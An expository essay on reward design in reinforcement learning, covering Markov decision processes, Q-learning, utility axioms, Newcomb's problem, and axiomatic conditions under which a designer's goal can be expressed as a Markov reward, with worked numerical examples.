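# Reinforcement learning, decision theory and the limited rationality of reward designers

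## Rewards, utilities and the two roles of designer and agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. A designer has to write the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, is relevant to this task because it specifies when numbers can represent a set of preferences and distinguishes different meanings of "choosing the best action". The designer is a person or team with limited time, memory and foresight, and these limits affect the reward function they write.

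### The learning loop

Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the basic model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward and is in a new state. The model is a Markov decision process, or MDP, if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. They also place the reward calculation outside the agent, even when it happens inside a robot's own body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

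The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which may give each action a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

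The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it in a given state and following the policy afterwards. One of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot that collects empty cans in an office, shows how the pieces fit. Its battery is either high or low. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that a spell of searching brings in 2 cans on average, worth 1 each. Searching on a high battery leaves it high half the time and low half the time. Searching on a low battery succeeds four times in five and leaves the battery low. Otherwise the battery dies, somebody has to rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward for that step is −3. Going home to recharge earns nothing. Under the policy "search when high, recharge when low", the expected return is 3.2 from a high battery and 1.6 from a low one, so 1.6 is the Q-value of recharging. The Q-value of searching on a low battery, just this once, is

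0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 3.2) = 1.96.

Searching scores higher, so a robot that maximises this reward will risk running out of charge. With a rescue penalty of −5, the figure would be 1.56 and recharging would score higher. The better action changes at a penalty of −4.8, and wanting a robot that collects cans without getting stranded is not enough to determine whether the penalty should be harsher or milder than that.

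The robot does not start out with these probabilities. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, estimates the Q-values from experience with one update per step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s and a are the state and the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a small step size. If the current estimate for searching on a low battery is 1.96, the best estimate for a high battery is 3.2 and α is 0.1, a single rescue lowers the first estimate to about 1.62. Because of the maximum, the estimates are for an agent that picks the highest-valued action from then on.

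### Utility over histories, reward per step

Decision theorists derive utilities from preferences. A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that preferred gambles have higher expected value. To find the numbers, one can assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then ask about gambles. If a person is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist whenever the preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) says that the person then behaves as though maximising expected utility. The person need not be aware of these numbers. The utility function also need not belong to the one who acts. Icard points out that an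 engineer may stipulate one to define a task for a machine.

For an agent that acts over time, it is natural to assign utilities to whole histories, the full sequences of observations and actions. A reward is a number for one step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple way to derive rewards from utilities, by setting the reward for each step to the change in utility that the step brings about. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history, if the empty history has utility 0. But each reward may depend on everything that happened before, so whoever computes it needs a complete memory of the past. A Markov reward, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, depends only on the most recent step.

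Suppose someone wants one cup of coffee and no second cup. A utility function over histories can easily express this preference, but a fixed reward per delivery can't, because the first cup should be rewarded and the second should not. The usual fix is to add "coffee already delivered" to the state, which works as long as someone has thought of it.

Utilities also tolerate a change that rewards may not. Adding 2 to the utility of every history leaves all preferences as they were. Now take a robot in a maze that receives −1 for every step until it gets out, a common choice because it favours a quick escape. Add 2 to each of those rewards and every step inside the maze earns +1, so that without discounting the robot does best never to leave. (In a discounted task that goes on for ever the addition is harmless, since it raises the value of every state by the same amount.)

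Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that the step-by-step form is nevertheless enough, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) describe the hypothesis as a way to organise thought about goals, much like the expected utility hypothesis before it, and credit it with giving rise to the field's research programme. They also stress that it holds only for goals that meet certain conditions.

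### The designer and the agent

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, from a learning agent, Bob, that maximises whatever reward it receives. Alice first has to settle what the task is and then find a signal that conveys it to Bob. They suggest treating reward as an answer to the second problem only. On this view, the task exists before the reward does, so one can ask whether the reward conveys it correctly.

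Alice may also know every detail of the environment, while Bob has to learn from interaction alone, with a restricted set of functions for modeling what it encounters. Bowling and colleagues formalize the same difference in information by defining preferences over histories of the designer's observations, which can include facts the agent never observes.

Alice plays the designer, the person or group whose preferences the agent should serve and who specifies the reward. The intended reward would express what the designer wants in every environment the agent may meet. The proxy reward is the one the designer actually writes down. One of Sutton and Barto's exercises shows how easily the two can differ. A designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and then finds that the robot is not getting better at escaping. The designer wanted the robot to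 escape quickly, but an escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand both have a return of exactly 1.

Designers can also go wrong by trying to help the agent. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them while losing the game. Sutton and Barto therefore advise designers to reward only the real goal, not their ideas about how to reach it. This advice is sound in chess, where the rules define winning, but less useful to a designer whose real goal has no such definition.

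### Bounded rationality on both sides

Expected utility theory is very demanding. In an old example that Icard repeats, a perfectly rational person would bet any sum on the correct millionth digit of π, because the digit is a matter of arithmetic, but hardly anyone could say what it is. Bounded rationality means choosing under limits of knowledge, memory, computation, time or consistency. The idea comes mainly from the economist Herbert Simon, whose papers of the 1950s treated a person's mental limits as part of the problem that the person has to solve.

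Icard notes that some people use the term for the many ways in which humans fall short of an ideal, while others use it for a separate standard suited to reasoners with limited resources. He adopts a version of the second sense, in which the value of a way of thinking is how well it does at the task minus a penalty for the resources it uses. His example is a mail-sorting machine that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian analysed in 1995. The machine can use any of several neural networks to read handwritten zip codes, but the more accurate ones may take longer, and the machine jams if the next parcel arrives too soon. If the time for each parcel is fixed, the best program runs the most accurate network that fits within it. That program will misread some codes that a slower network would have read correctly, but by this standard it is still doing as well as it can.

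The limits may lie with the agent, the designer or both. A bounded Bob may do badly with a reward that would suit a perfect maximiser. Alice, if she is bounded, may be unable to compute the reward she would like to give, as Bowling and colleagues point out for rewards that need a complete memory of the history. She may also be inconsistent, since Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists found many ways in which people's choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it, and that their theorem assumes goals that somebody can express rationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it helps the designer less, because expressing a goal is itself behaviour, in which people compare outcomes, pick numbers and stop when they run out of time.

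### Newcomb's problem

Even if the reward is right and neither party has any limits, the instruction to take the action with the highest expected utility can mean two things. The standard illustration is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed you would take that box alone. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) work through a version in which the predictor is right 90% of the time.

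| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes | Expected value, given your choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the action with the highest expected utility when the action itself is treated as evidence about the world. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both is evidence that the million is not there, so the expected value is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. An evidential theorist therefore takes one box, and with these prizes would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

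Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The predictor has already acted, so your choice cannot affect whether the million is there. If the probability that it is there is p, taking one box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. A causal theorist therefore takes both, since doing so adds $1,000 whatever p is.

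Arguing that an option is better "either way" can be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. She overlooks that studying changes her chance of passing. Causal theorists hold that their argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem avoids this error, because the choice of boxes does not change the prediction.

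Evidential theorists answer that most people who take one box get a million and most people who take both do not. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the causal theorist's reply, a comparison with air travel in which business-class passengers are richer than the rest, but flying business class will not make anyone rich. The chapter also describes a hypothetical friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wishes you well. She would advise taking both boxes whatever she had seen. Philosophers still disagree after more than fifty years.

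Some causal decision theorists grant that a person who expects to face Newcomb's problem would do well to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but they insist that taking one box is still irrational. A person already facing the boxes can no longer use that advice, but a designer can, because designers choose or train a whole policy before the agent faces any boxes. Which decision theory the trained agent then follows depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the reward.

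### The designer's decisions in order

A designer who wants such an agent to serve a goal has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. whether a reward per step can express the goal at all;
2. if it cannot, whether to enlarge the state, change the goal or give up on a single sum of rewards;
3. how the agent should turn Q-values into actions, for instance by always taking the best one or by taking better ones more often;
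4. which decision theory the learning algorithm amounts to, in case outcomes are correlated with the agent's policy in the way Newcomb's boxes are;
5. what the overseer, the person or program that scores the agent's actions, should look at before giving a score;
6. how far to adjust the reward to an agent that can learn and compute only so much;
7. how to write the reward with the foresight, memory and time available;
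8. whether the agent should take the written reward as the goal itself or as evidence of the goal;
9. if as evidence, which model of the designer's mistakes the agent should use to interpret it.

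## Testing whether a goal can be written as a reward

Before writing a reward, a designer can test her goal by comparing gambles over what might happen. If her comparisons satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function can represent the goal. Expressing the goal as a reward at each step requires a fifth condition, which concerns how the past affects her preferences about the future.

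### The four axioms

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. Let A, B and C be outcomes, or gambles over outcomes. A ≿ B means the robot's designer finds A at least as good as B, and A ∼ B means she is indifferent between them. The gamble pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. The designer has to rank a quick delivery that dents the parcel against a slow one that leaves it intact. She may be indifferent, but she can't leave the pair unranked.
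- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. If she prefers delivery today to delivery tomorrow, and delivery tomorrow to a lost parcel, she has to prefer delivery today to a lost parcel. Otherwise each of the three utilities would have to be larger than the next, all the way round a circle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. Suppose she would rather have the parcel on the recipient's desk than in the post room. A 30% chance that the building is closed, in which case the robot brings the parcel back either way, must not change that preference.
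- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p. With delivery today as A, delivery tomorrow as B and a lost parcel as C, there have to be odds at which gambling on today is exactly as good as the certainty of tomorrow. She may insist on a 99% chance of success, but she can't refuse the gamble at all odds short of certainty.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence by imagining a coin that has been tossed but not yet shown. If it landed heads, the designer gets C whatever she chooses, so her choice matters only if it landed tails. In that case she is choosing between A and B, so her preference between those two should determine her choice.

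By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that

A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. If u works, so does k·u + c for any constant c and any positive k, and no other function works. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

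### A reward that depends on the whole history

Write h·t for a history h followed by one more step t, where a step is an action together with what the agent observes next. With the empty history again at 0, the reward that equals the change in utility is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Suppose there are only two kinds of step, a and b, and the designer's utilities are u(a) = 1, u(b) = 0.4 and u(ab) = 1.36. Then b earns 0.4 at the start but 0.36 after an a. These rewards add up to the right utility, since 1 + 0.36 = 1.36, but the reward for b depends on what came before it.

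After a different history, the reward for b could be anything, because the four axioms treat histories as unrelated items and don't connect the utility of ab with the utility of b. With two kinds of step there are 1,024 histories of length ten, and the designer would have to supply a separate utility for each. For b to have the same reward after every history, her preferences at different times have to be consistent with one another.

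### Discounts that vary from step to step

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out one way for them to fit. Pitis added three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, and the one that matters most is dynamic consistency: the designer must rank plans for the time after an action in the same way just before the action and just after it. The plans then have two utility functions, one from before and one from after, and both produce the same ranking. By the uniqueness part of the utility theorem, the earlier one can only be a stretched and shifted copy of the later one. The shift is the reward for the action and the stretch is a discount:

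U(s, a, then plan Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(s′, Π).

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Reinforcement learning usually uses the same recursion with a constant discount γ. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same everywhere, and Pitis gives an example in which it must vary. An agent walks along a cliff forever, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

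| What the agent does | Utility | Value in the model with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Starts in the middle and jumps down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Starts in the middle, walks one step, then jumps | 70 | 70 |
| Starts at the top and jumps down twice | 70 | 70 |
| Starts at the top, walks one step, then jumps twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stays on the high path for ever | 50 | −30 |
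| Stays on the middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |

To fit the utilities in the first five rows with γ = 0.9, the reward per step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 on the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 on the high path. The discounted total for walking forever is then −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path, which puts the two paths in the wrong order. Changing γ doesn't help, because the middle path's reward per step is always higher, by 10 × (1 − γ). But a discount of 0.5 for steps along the high path, 0.875 for steps along the middle path and 0.9 for everything else reproduces all seven utilities.

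Pitis allows a discount above 1 in places. Suppose an agent trying to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides down to the middle. Each attempt earns 25, and the discount on the high path is 1.2. An agent that keeps trying until it first trips, then jumps to the low path, has a utility of U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives U = 182.5. The sum stays finite because the agent is certain to trip eventually.

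A designer who cares only about the best policy can keep a fixed discount. Pitis proved that for any γ below 1 there is a reward under which the best policy stays the best and keeps its utility. But the reward may misrank the other policies, as it did with the two upper paths, and an agent that never finds the best policy will choose among these. Pitis calls this a potentially serious problem and points out that humans, the only general-purpose agents known at the time, are also boundedly rational.

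### Forgetting the past

Pitis's axioms apply to pairs of a starting state and a complete future policy, and Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way for people to express preferences over such things. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use finite histories instead, and a single extra axiom called memorylessness. Let L and M be gambles over what happens next, and let τ be any history that leads up to them. Then

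τ·L ≿ τ·M exactly when L ≿ M.

This means the designer can ignore what has already happened when she compares what might happen next. The stretch-and-shift argument applies again, so the utility of a step t followed by a history τ is r(t) + m(t)·u(τ), where the multiplier m(t) is positive. She now needs two numbers for each step, r(t) and m(t), instead of one utility for each history.

This is still more general than a plain sum of rewards. Suppose the parcel robot can take a shortcut across a wet floor, which saves a minute worth 1 but wrecks the robot nine times in ten, so m is 0.1. The dry route has a reward of 0 and an m of 1. On the next floor, a good route is worth 10 and a fair one 9. Taken separately, the shortcut beats the dry route and the good route beats the fair one. But the shortcut followed by the good route is worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while the dry route followed by the fair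 one is worth 9. Memorylessness allows this reversal, but a plain sum doesn't, because adding the two higher rewards always gives the higher total.

To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Under additivity, exchanging one past for another in only one branch of a gamble doesn't change the preference, so all the multipliers can be 1. For goals such as winning at chess, where only the final position counts, they add an even stricter axiom, under which the utility of a history is the value of its last state minus the value of its first. This axiom would not fit gymnastics, where judges score the whole routine.

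### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues cover both the discounted and the undiscounted case with one axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For every step t there has to be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

The formula can be read as a choice about which of two possible futures, A and B, to delay by putting the step t before it. The gamble on the left delays A, and the gamble on the right delays B. If γ(t) = 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses, and the designer shouldn't care which future is delayed.

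If γ(t) = 0.5, a delayed future counts for half as much, so the delayed future in each gamble has a probability of 2/3 to compensate. On the left, A is delayed and has a weight of 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3, while B is not delayed and keeps its full probability of 1/3. On the right, A and B swap places, so each still has a weight of 1/3. The step t also has a probability of 2/3 on both sides. The designer therefore has no reason to favour either gamble, unless going through t changes how she feels about A compared with B.

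The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function with u(empty history) = 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where r depends on nothing but the step. One direction of the proof takes a few lines. Let A be the history h and B the empty history, define r(t) as u(t), and write the indifference as an equation between expected utilities. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = u(t) + γ(t)·u(h), which is the formula. Applied repeatedly, it turns the utility of a history into r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on.

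Bowling and colleagues show that, given the other four axioms, the fifth amounts to the earlier axiom of memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, and to that of additivity if γ(t) is always 1. Read strictly, however, memorylessness rules out γ(t) = 0, which a designer wants for a step that ends the task, since nothing afterwards matters. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, allow for this case by letting each event either preserve all preferences about the future or erase all of them. They also show that a version of the fifth axiom with one γ for all events gives the standard discounted return.

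### Whose observations the goal is about

The theorem does not specify whose histories the preferences are about. Bowling and colleagues begin with the agent's own, so any two situations that produce the same observations for the agent have the same utility. A cleaning robot has then achieved its goal if its camera shows a spotless floor, even if the dust is under the carpet.

If the designer cares about the dust, her goal concerns her own observations. The five axioms must then hold for her preferences over her own histories, and the reward is a function of what she observes. The reward may, for instance, depend on the full state of the environment even if the agent sees only part of it. Her record can also include a note about the past, such as "coffee already delivered", and a goal that fails the test on observations alone may pass once the note is added.

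With varying discounts, the designer can send the agent r(t) and γ(t) separately, or multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts and send only the product. Bowling and colleagues choose the product because the agent then receives one number, as usual. In the earlier example, b after a would arrive as 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. This is the same history-dependent reward as before, so the number the agent receives is still not Markov. The fifth axiom does save memory, because whoever computes the signal has to keep only a running product of discounts instead of the whole history.

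### An elicitation, worked through

A designer could test her goal as follows. There are two kinds of step, a and b, and the empty history, "nothing", has utility 0. She prefers a to nothing, so she can fix the unit by setting r(a) = 1.

Next she compares getting b for certain with gambles that give a with some probability and otherwise nothing. If she is indifferent when the probability of a is 40%, then r(b) = 0.4.

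To find the discount after a, she needs the value of a sequence that starts with a. Suppose she is indifferent between getting a for certain and a gamble with a 73.5% chance of the sequence ab and nothing otherwise. Since r(a) = 1, ab is worth 1/0.735, or about 1.36. By the theorem, 1.36 = r(a) + γ(a)·r(b) = 1 + γ(a) × 0.4, so γ(a) = 0.9.

So far, she could have failed only by giving an answer that put γ(a) outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if ab had been worth 1.5, γ(a) would have been 1.25. The sequence aa is a stricter test, because its value must be 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. To pass, she must be indifferent between a for certain and a 52.6% chance of aa.

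Suppose she says 50% instead, which makes aa worth 2. This answer is reasonable on its own and would give γ(a) = 1, but it conflicts with what she said about ab. If γ(a) were 1, she would have to be indifferent between a fair coin toss for ab or nothing and a fair coin toss for a or b, but the first is worth 0.68 to her and the second 0.7. If γ(a) were 0.9, she would have to be indifferent between a for certain and a 52.6% chance of aa, but a is worth 1 to her and the gamble 1.05. No value of γ(a) fits both answers, so the fifth axiom fails and there is no Markov reward for these preferences over a and b. Her preferences still satisfy the four older axioms, so she still has a utility function.

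If she answers 1.9, we can find γ(b) by asking one more question, about b followed by something else. The four numbers r(a), r(b), γ(a) and γ(b) then determine the utility of every history, including all 1,024 of length ten. Being able to infer so much from so few answers shows how strong the fifth axiom is.

### The published algorithm

Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs the reward in general. It lists the empty history, every single step t and every doubled step tt, and sorts the list by the designer's preferences. For each item it then searches for the break-even gamble between the best and the worst item on the list, narrowing down the probability until the remaining error is small. It shifts the resulting numbers so that the empty history has utility 0, and sets

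r(t) = u(t) and γ(t) = u(tt)/u(t) − 1.

In the example, γ(a) = 1.9/1 − 1 = 0.9.

The formula for γ(t) divides by zero when a step is worth nothing in itself. Such steps are common: recharging earned the can-collecting robot nothing, and in many tasks every step before the last has a reward of 0. By the theorem, we can instead follow t with a history h of nonzero value and compute γ(t) = (u(t·h) − u(t))/u(h). For example, if a is worth 1, c is worth 0 and ca is worth 0.8, then γ(c) = (0.8 − 0)/1 = 0.8.

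The algorithm also assumes the five axioms without checking them. It never compares ab with anything. For the designer who values aa at 2, it would return γ(a) = 1 and build a reward that values ab at 1.4, although she valued it at 1.36. Testing whether a goal satisfies the axioms requires asking the designer more questions than the algorithm needs and checking whether her answers agree.

The number of necessary comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps, which Bowling and colleagues count as efficient, but it can still be large. With 10 actions and 1,000 observations, there are 10,000 possible steps and 20,001 histories to sort, which takes roughly a quarter of a million comparisons. Human answers are also noisy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that people's preferences drift and that even the visual display of the options affects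 them. A mismatch such as 1.95 where the theorem requires 1.9 may therefore come from the interview rather than the goal. Repeating the questions will expose random slips but not a lasting bias.

### Reward as syntax

In the elicitation, the designer chose r(a) = 1 freely. She would have expressed the same preferences with r(a) = 10 and r(b) = 4. Abel and Ho (2026) generalize from facts like this one in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They borrow the linguists' distinction between syntax, the form of an expression and the rules for combining its parts, and semantics, its meaning. In their view, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards are like words in that they combine, and the value they form over time and across possibilities refers to a preference.

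Two different rewards can then have the same meaning, as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" do. Abel and Ho mostly take that meaning to be an ordering over policies, but when they discuss adding extra rewards as encouragement, they count the meaning as unchanged if the best behaviour is unchanged. Pitis's cliff example shows that these two standards can give different results. The fixed-discount model and the original utilities have the same best policy but rank the high and middle paths differently. They mean the same for an agent that will find the best policy. A designer who expects her agent to fall short should use the stricter standard, which compares the whole ordering.

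Abel and Ho also ask whether a designer should start from the reward or from the preference. Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly started from the reward, because algorithms can compute with it easily. The five axioms start from the preference, and a designer who uses them can discover that her preference has no Markov reward before she tries to write one.

### Does the theorem settle the reward hypothesis?

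Bowling and colleagues try to settle Sutton's hypothesis by specifying completely the conditions under which it holds, and they say in advance that the result will not be a simple yes or no. Some later writers treat the matter as closed. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the hypothesis "axiomatically settled" and does not contest it on its own terms, but argues that the goals of living things, from regulating temperature to surviving long enough to reproduce, still challenge it.

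There is a good case that the theorem only restates the hypothesis. Put the fifth axiom into utilities, rearrange it, and it becomes

u(t·A) − γ(t)·u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)·u(B).

So the quantity on each side is the same for every future, and writing it as r(t) gives the theorem's formula. A sceptic who doubts that every goal has a Markov reward will doubt the axiom for the same reason, and the proof doesn't help them decide which of the two to believe.

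But memorylessness yields nearly the same formula and can be stated without rewards or discounts. A designer can ask whether, given her goal, the past should affect her preferences about the future. The one-cup coffee drinker can tell at once that it should. It is not obvious beforehand that a yes-or-no condition on rankings, together with the four older axioms, allows only two numbers per step.

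Whether the hypothesis holds also depends on what counts as a cumulative sum. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that a sum of rewards may not be enough for memoryless preferences, which may also need a multiplier. Bowling and colleagues derive almost the same structure, but they call the multiplier a discount and count the hypothesis as true for those preferences. Sutton's wording, the sum of a single number that the agent receives, best fits the case γ(t) = 1, which has the strictest axiom.

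Whether the hypothesis holds also depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if a goal were just a desired policy, with one right action in each state, the hypothesis would be trivially true, because a designer could give a reward of +1 for the right action and −1 for any other. Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a ranking of all gambles over finite histories. They count one policy as better than another if, from some time onwards, the designer always prefers the histories the first has produced so far to those the second has produced. Abel and Ho describe this as a natural choice but only one among several, and cite *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) for work on other kinds of goals, such as keeping a total within a given range. They leave open which axioms goals should satisfy.

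The theorem therefore establishes which complete rankings of this kind a Markov reward can express. No theorem could show that people's goals are such rankings. This limit matters less for a designer than for the hypothesis, because she only needs to know whether her own goal can be written as a reward, and a few well-chosen gambles can show that it can't.

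## Handling goals that fail the test

A designer whose goal fails the test can enlarge the state, change the goal or give up on a single sum of rewards. Which of these helps depends on which condition the goal violates.

### Goals about policies

Abel and colleagues let the designer state a goal by dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The reward must give every acceptable policy the same expected return from the start state, and every other policy a lower return. They describe two small environments in which no Markov reward can do this.

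In one goal that fails the test, an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that neither of them reaches. For example, the acceptable policy might keep a robot in the hall and switch it off if it were ever in the stairwell, while the unacceptable one also keeps it in the hall but would have it keep driving in the stairwell. Both policies produce the same experience, so they have the same return whatever the reward is. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to an assumption the goal breaks, rather than to any of the axioms. They assume beforehand that preferences between policies come from preferences between the histories those policies produce.

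If the robot can't get into the stairwell, the designer loses nothing by leaving its behaviour there unspecified. If she worries that somebody might carry it there, her model of the environment is wrong, and she should add a small chance of that to the model. The two policies then produce different histories, and a reward for switching off can separate them. Learning will be slower, because the robot will seldom visit the stairwell unless she starts some of its training runs there.

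The other counterexample is a goal that requires different actions in two states. Suppose a robot visits a left room and then a right room, and can mop or vacuum in each. The designer wants one room mopped and the other vacuumed, but it doesn't matter which. Let m₁ and v₁ be the rewards for mopping and vacuuming on the left, and m₂ and v₂ those on the right. Then m₁ + v₂ and v₁ + m₂ must each be larger than both m₁ + m₂ and v₁ + v₂. But the two acceptable totals add up to m₁ + v₁ + m₂ + v₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals can't both be larger. Discounting the second room doesn't help, since it only rescales m₂ and v₂.

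This goal violates the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The designer prefers to have the right room vacuumed if the left was mopped, and mopped if the left was vacuumed. A Markov reward can't reverse the ranking of what comes next based on what was done before.

The easiest repair is to drop one of the two acceptable policies. A reward can always single out "mop left, vacuum right", and a designer who likes both policies equally loses only some flexibility, for instance if the mop breaks. To keep both, she can add a record of what the robot did in the left room to the state and give a reward of 1 for doing the other job in the right room.

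*Neural Reward Machines* (2024) describes a systematic form of this repair. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks progress on the task, and adding its state to the agent's state makes the reward Markov. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent sees an image of itself on a grid of items. The image shows which item the agent is on but not which ones it has visited, so the automaton has to keep track of those. The idea predates the term "reward machine". *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) labels each state with enough of the history to determine the immediate reward.

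Adding memory to the state makes the problem larger to learn. Abel and colleagues mention the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Adding the last direction to the state turns a grid of 100 cells into about 400 states, and remembering ten separate yes-or-no facts can multiply the number of states by 1,024. Some goals need more than any finite amount of memory. For example, a robot that must deliver equally often to two buildings, for as long as it runs, needs a count that can grow without limit.

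Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. More sets had one when the researchers required only that each acceptable policy be better than every unacceptable one, rather than that all acceptable policies also be equally good. If the designer objects only to vacuuming both rooms, for example, a reward of 1 for mopping and 0 for vacuuming gives the acceptable policies totals of 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one 0. But the agent will then always mop both rooms, even though the designer did not prefer that to mopping only one.

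### Goals about risk

Bowling and colleagues use an example to show that a goal can require memory. A fair coin pays the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then picks a further payment of 0 or 1. The designer wants a high total but dislikes variation, so she scores each policy by the total's mean minus λ times its variance.

If the agent picks the opposite of the reward from the coin flip, the total is always 1 and the score is 1. If it always picks 1, the total is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the mean is 1.5, the variance is 0.25 and the score is 1.5 − 0.25λ. If λ is greater than 2, picking the opposite scores higher, but the agent has to remember the reward from the flip. If the state doesn't record that reward, no Markov reward can produce this behaviour, because an agent that maximises a Markov reward in an MDP never needs memory beyond the state.

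Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and recommend enlarging the state. A larger state supplies the memory, but the objective also violates the independence axiom. Suppose λ is 3. A certain total of 2 scores higher than a certain total of 1. If each is mixed with a 50% chance of a total of 1, the first becomes an even gamble between 1 and 2, which scores 0.75, while the second is still a certain 1, which scores 1. The preference reverses, so no utility function represents it. If the state includes the coin, the designer could still reward the agent for picking the opposite, but only because she has already worked out the best policy herself.

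A better repair is to replace the variance with an objective that is an expected utility. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires and colleagues) adds one number, called the stock, to the state. Without discounting, the stock is a starting value chosen by the designer plus all the rewards so far. The designer then picks a function f and asks the agent to maximise the expected value of f(final stock). To turn this into an ordinary reward, she can give the agent a reward of f(new stock) − f(old stock) at each step. This is the change-in-utility reward again, but computing it requires remembering only one number about the past.

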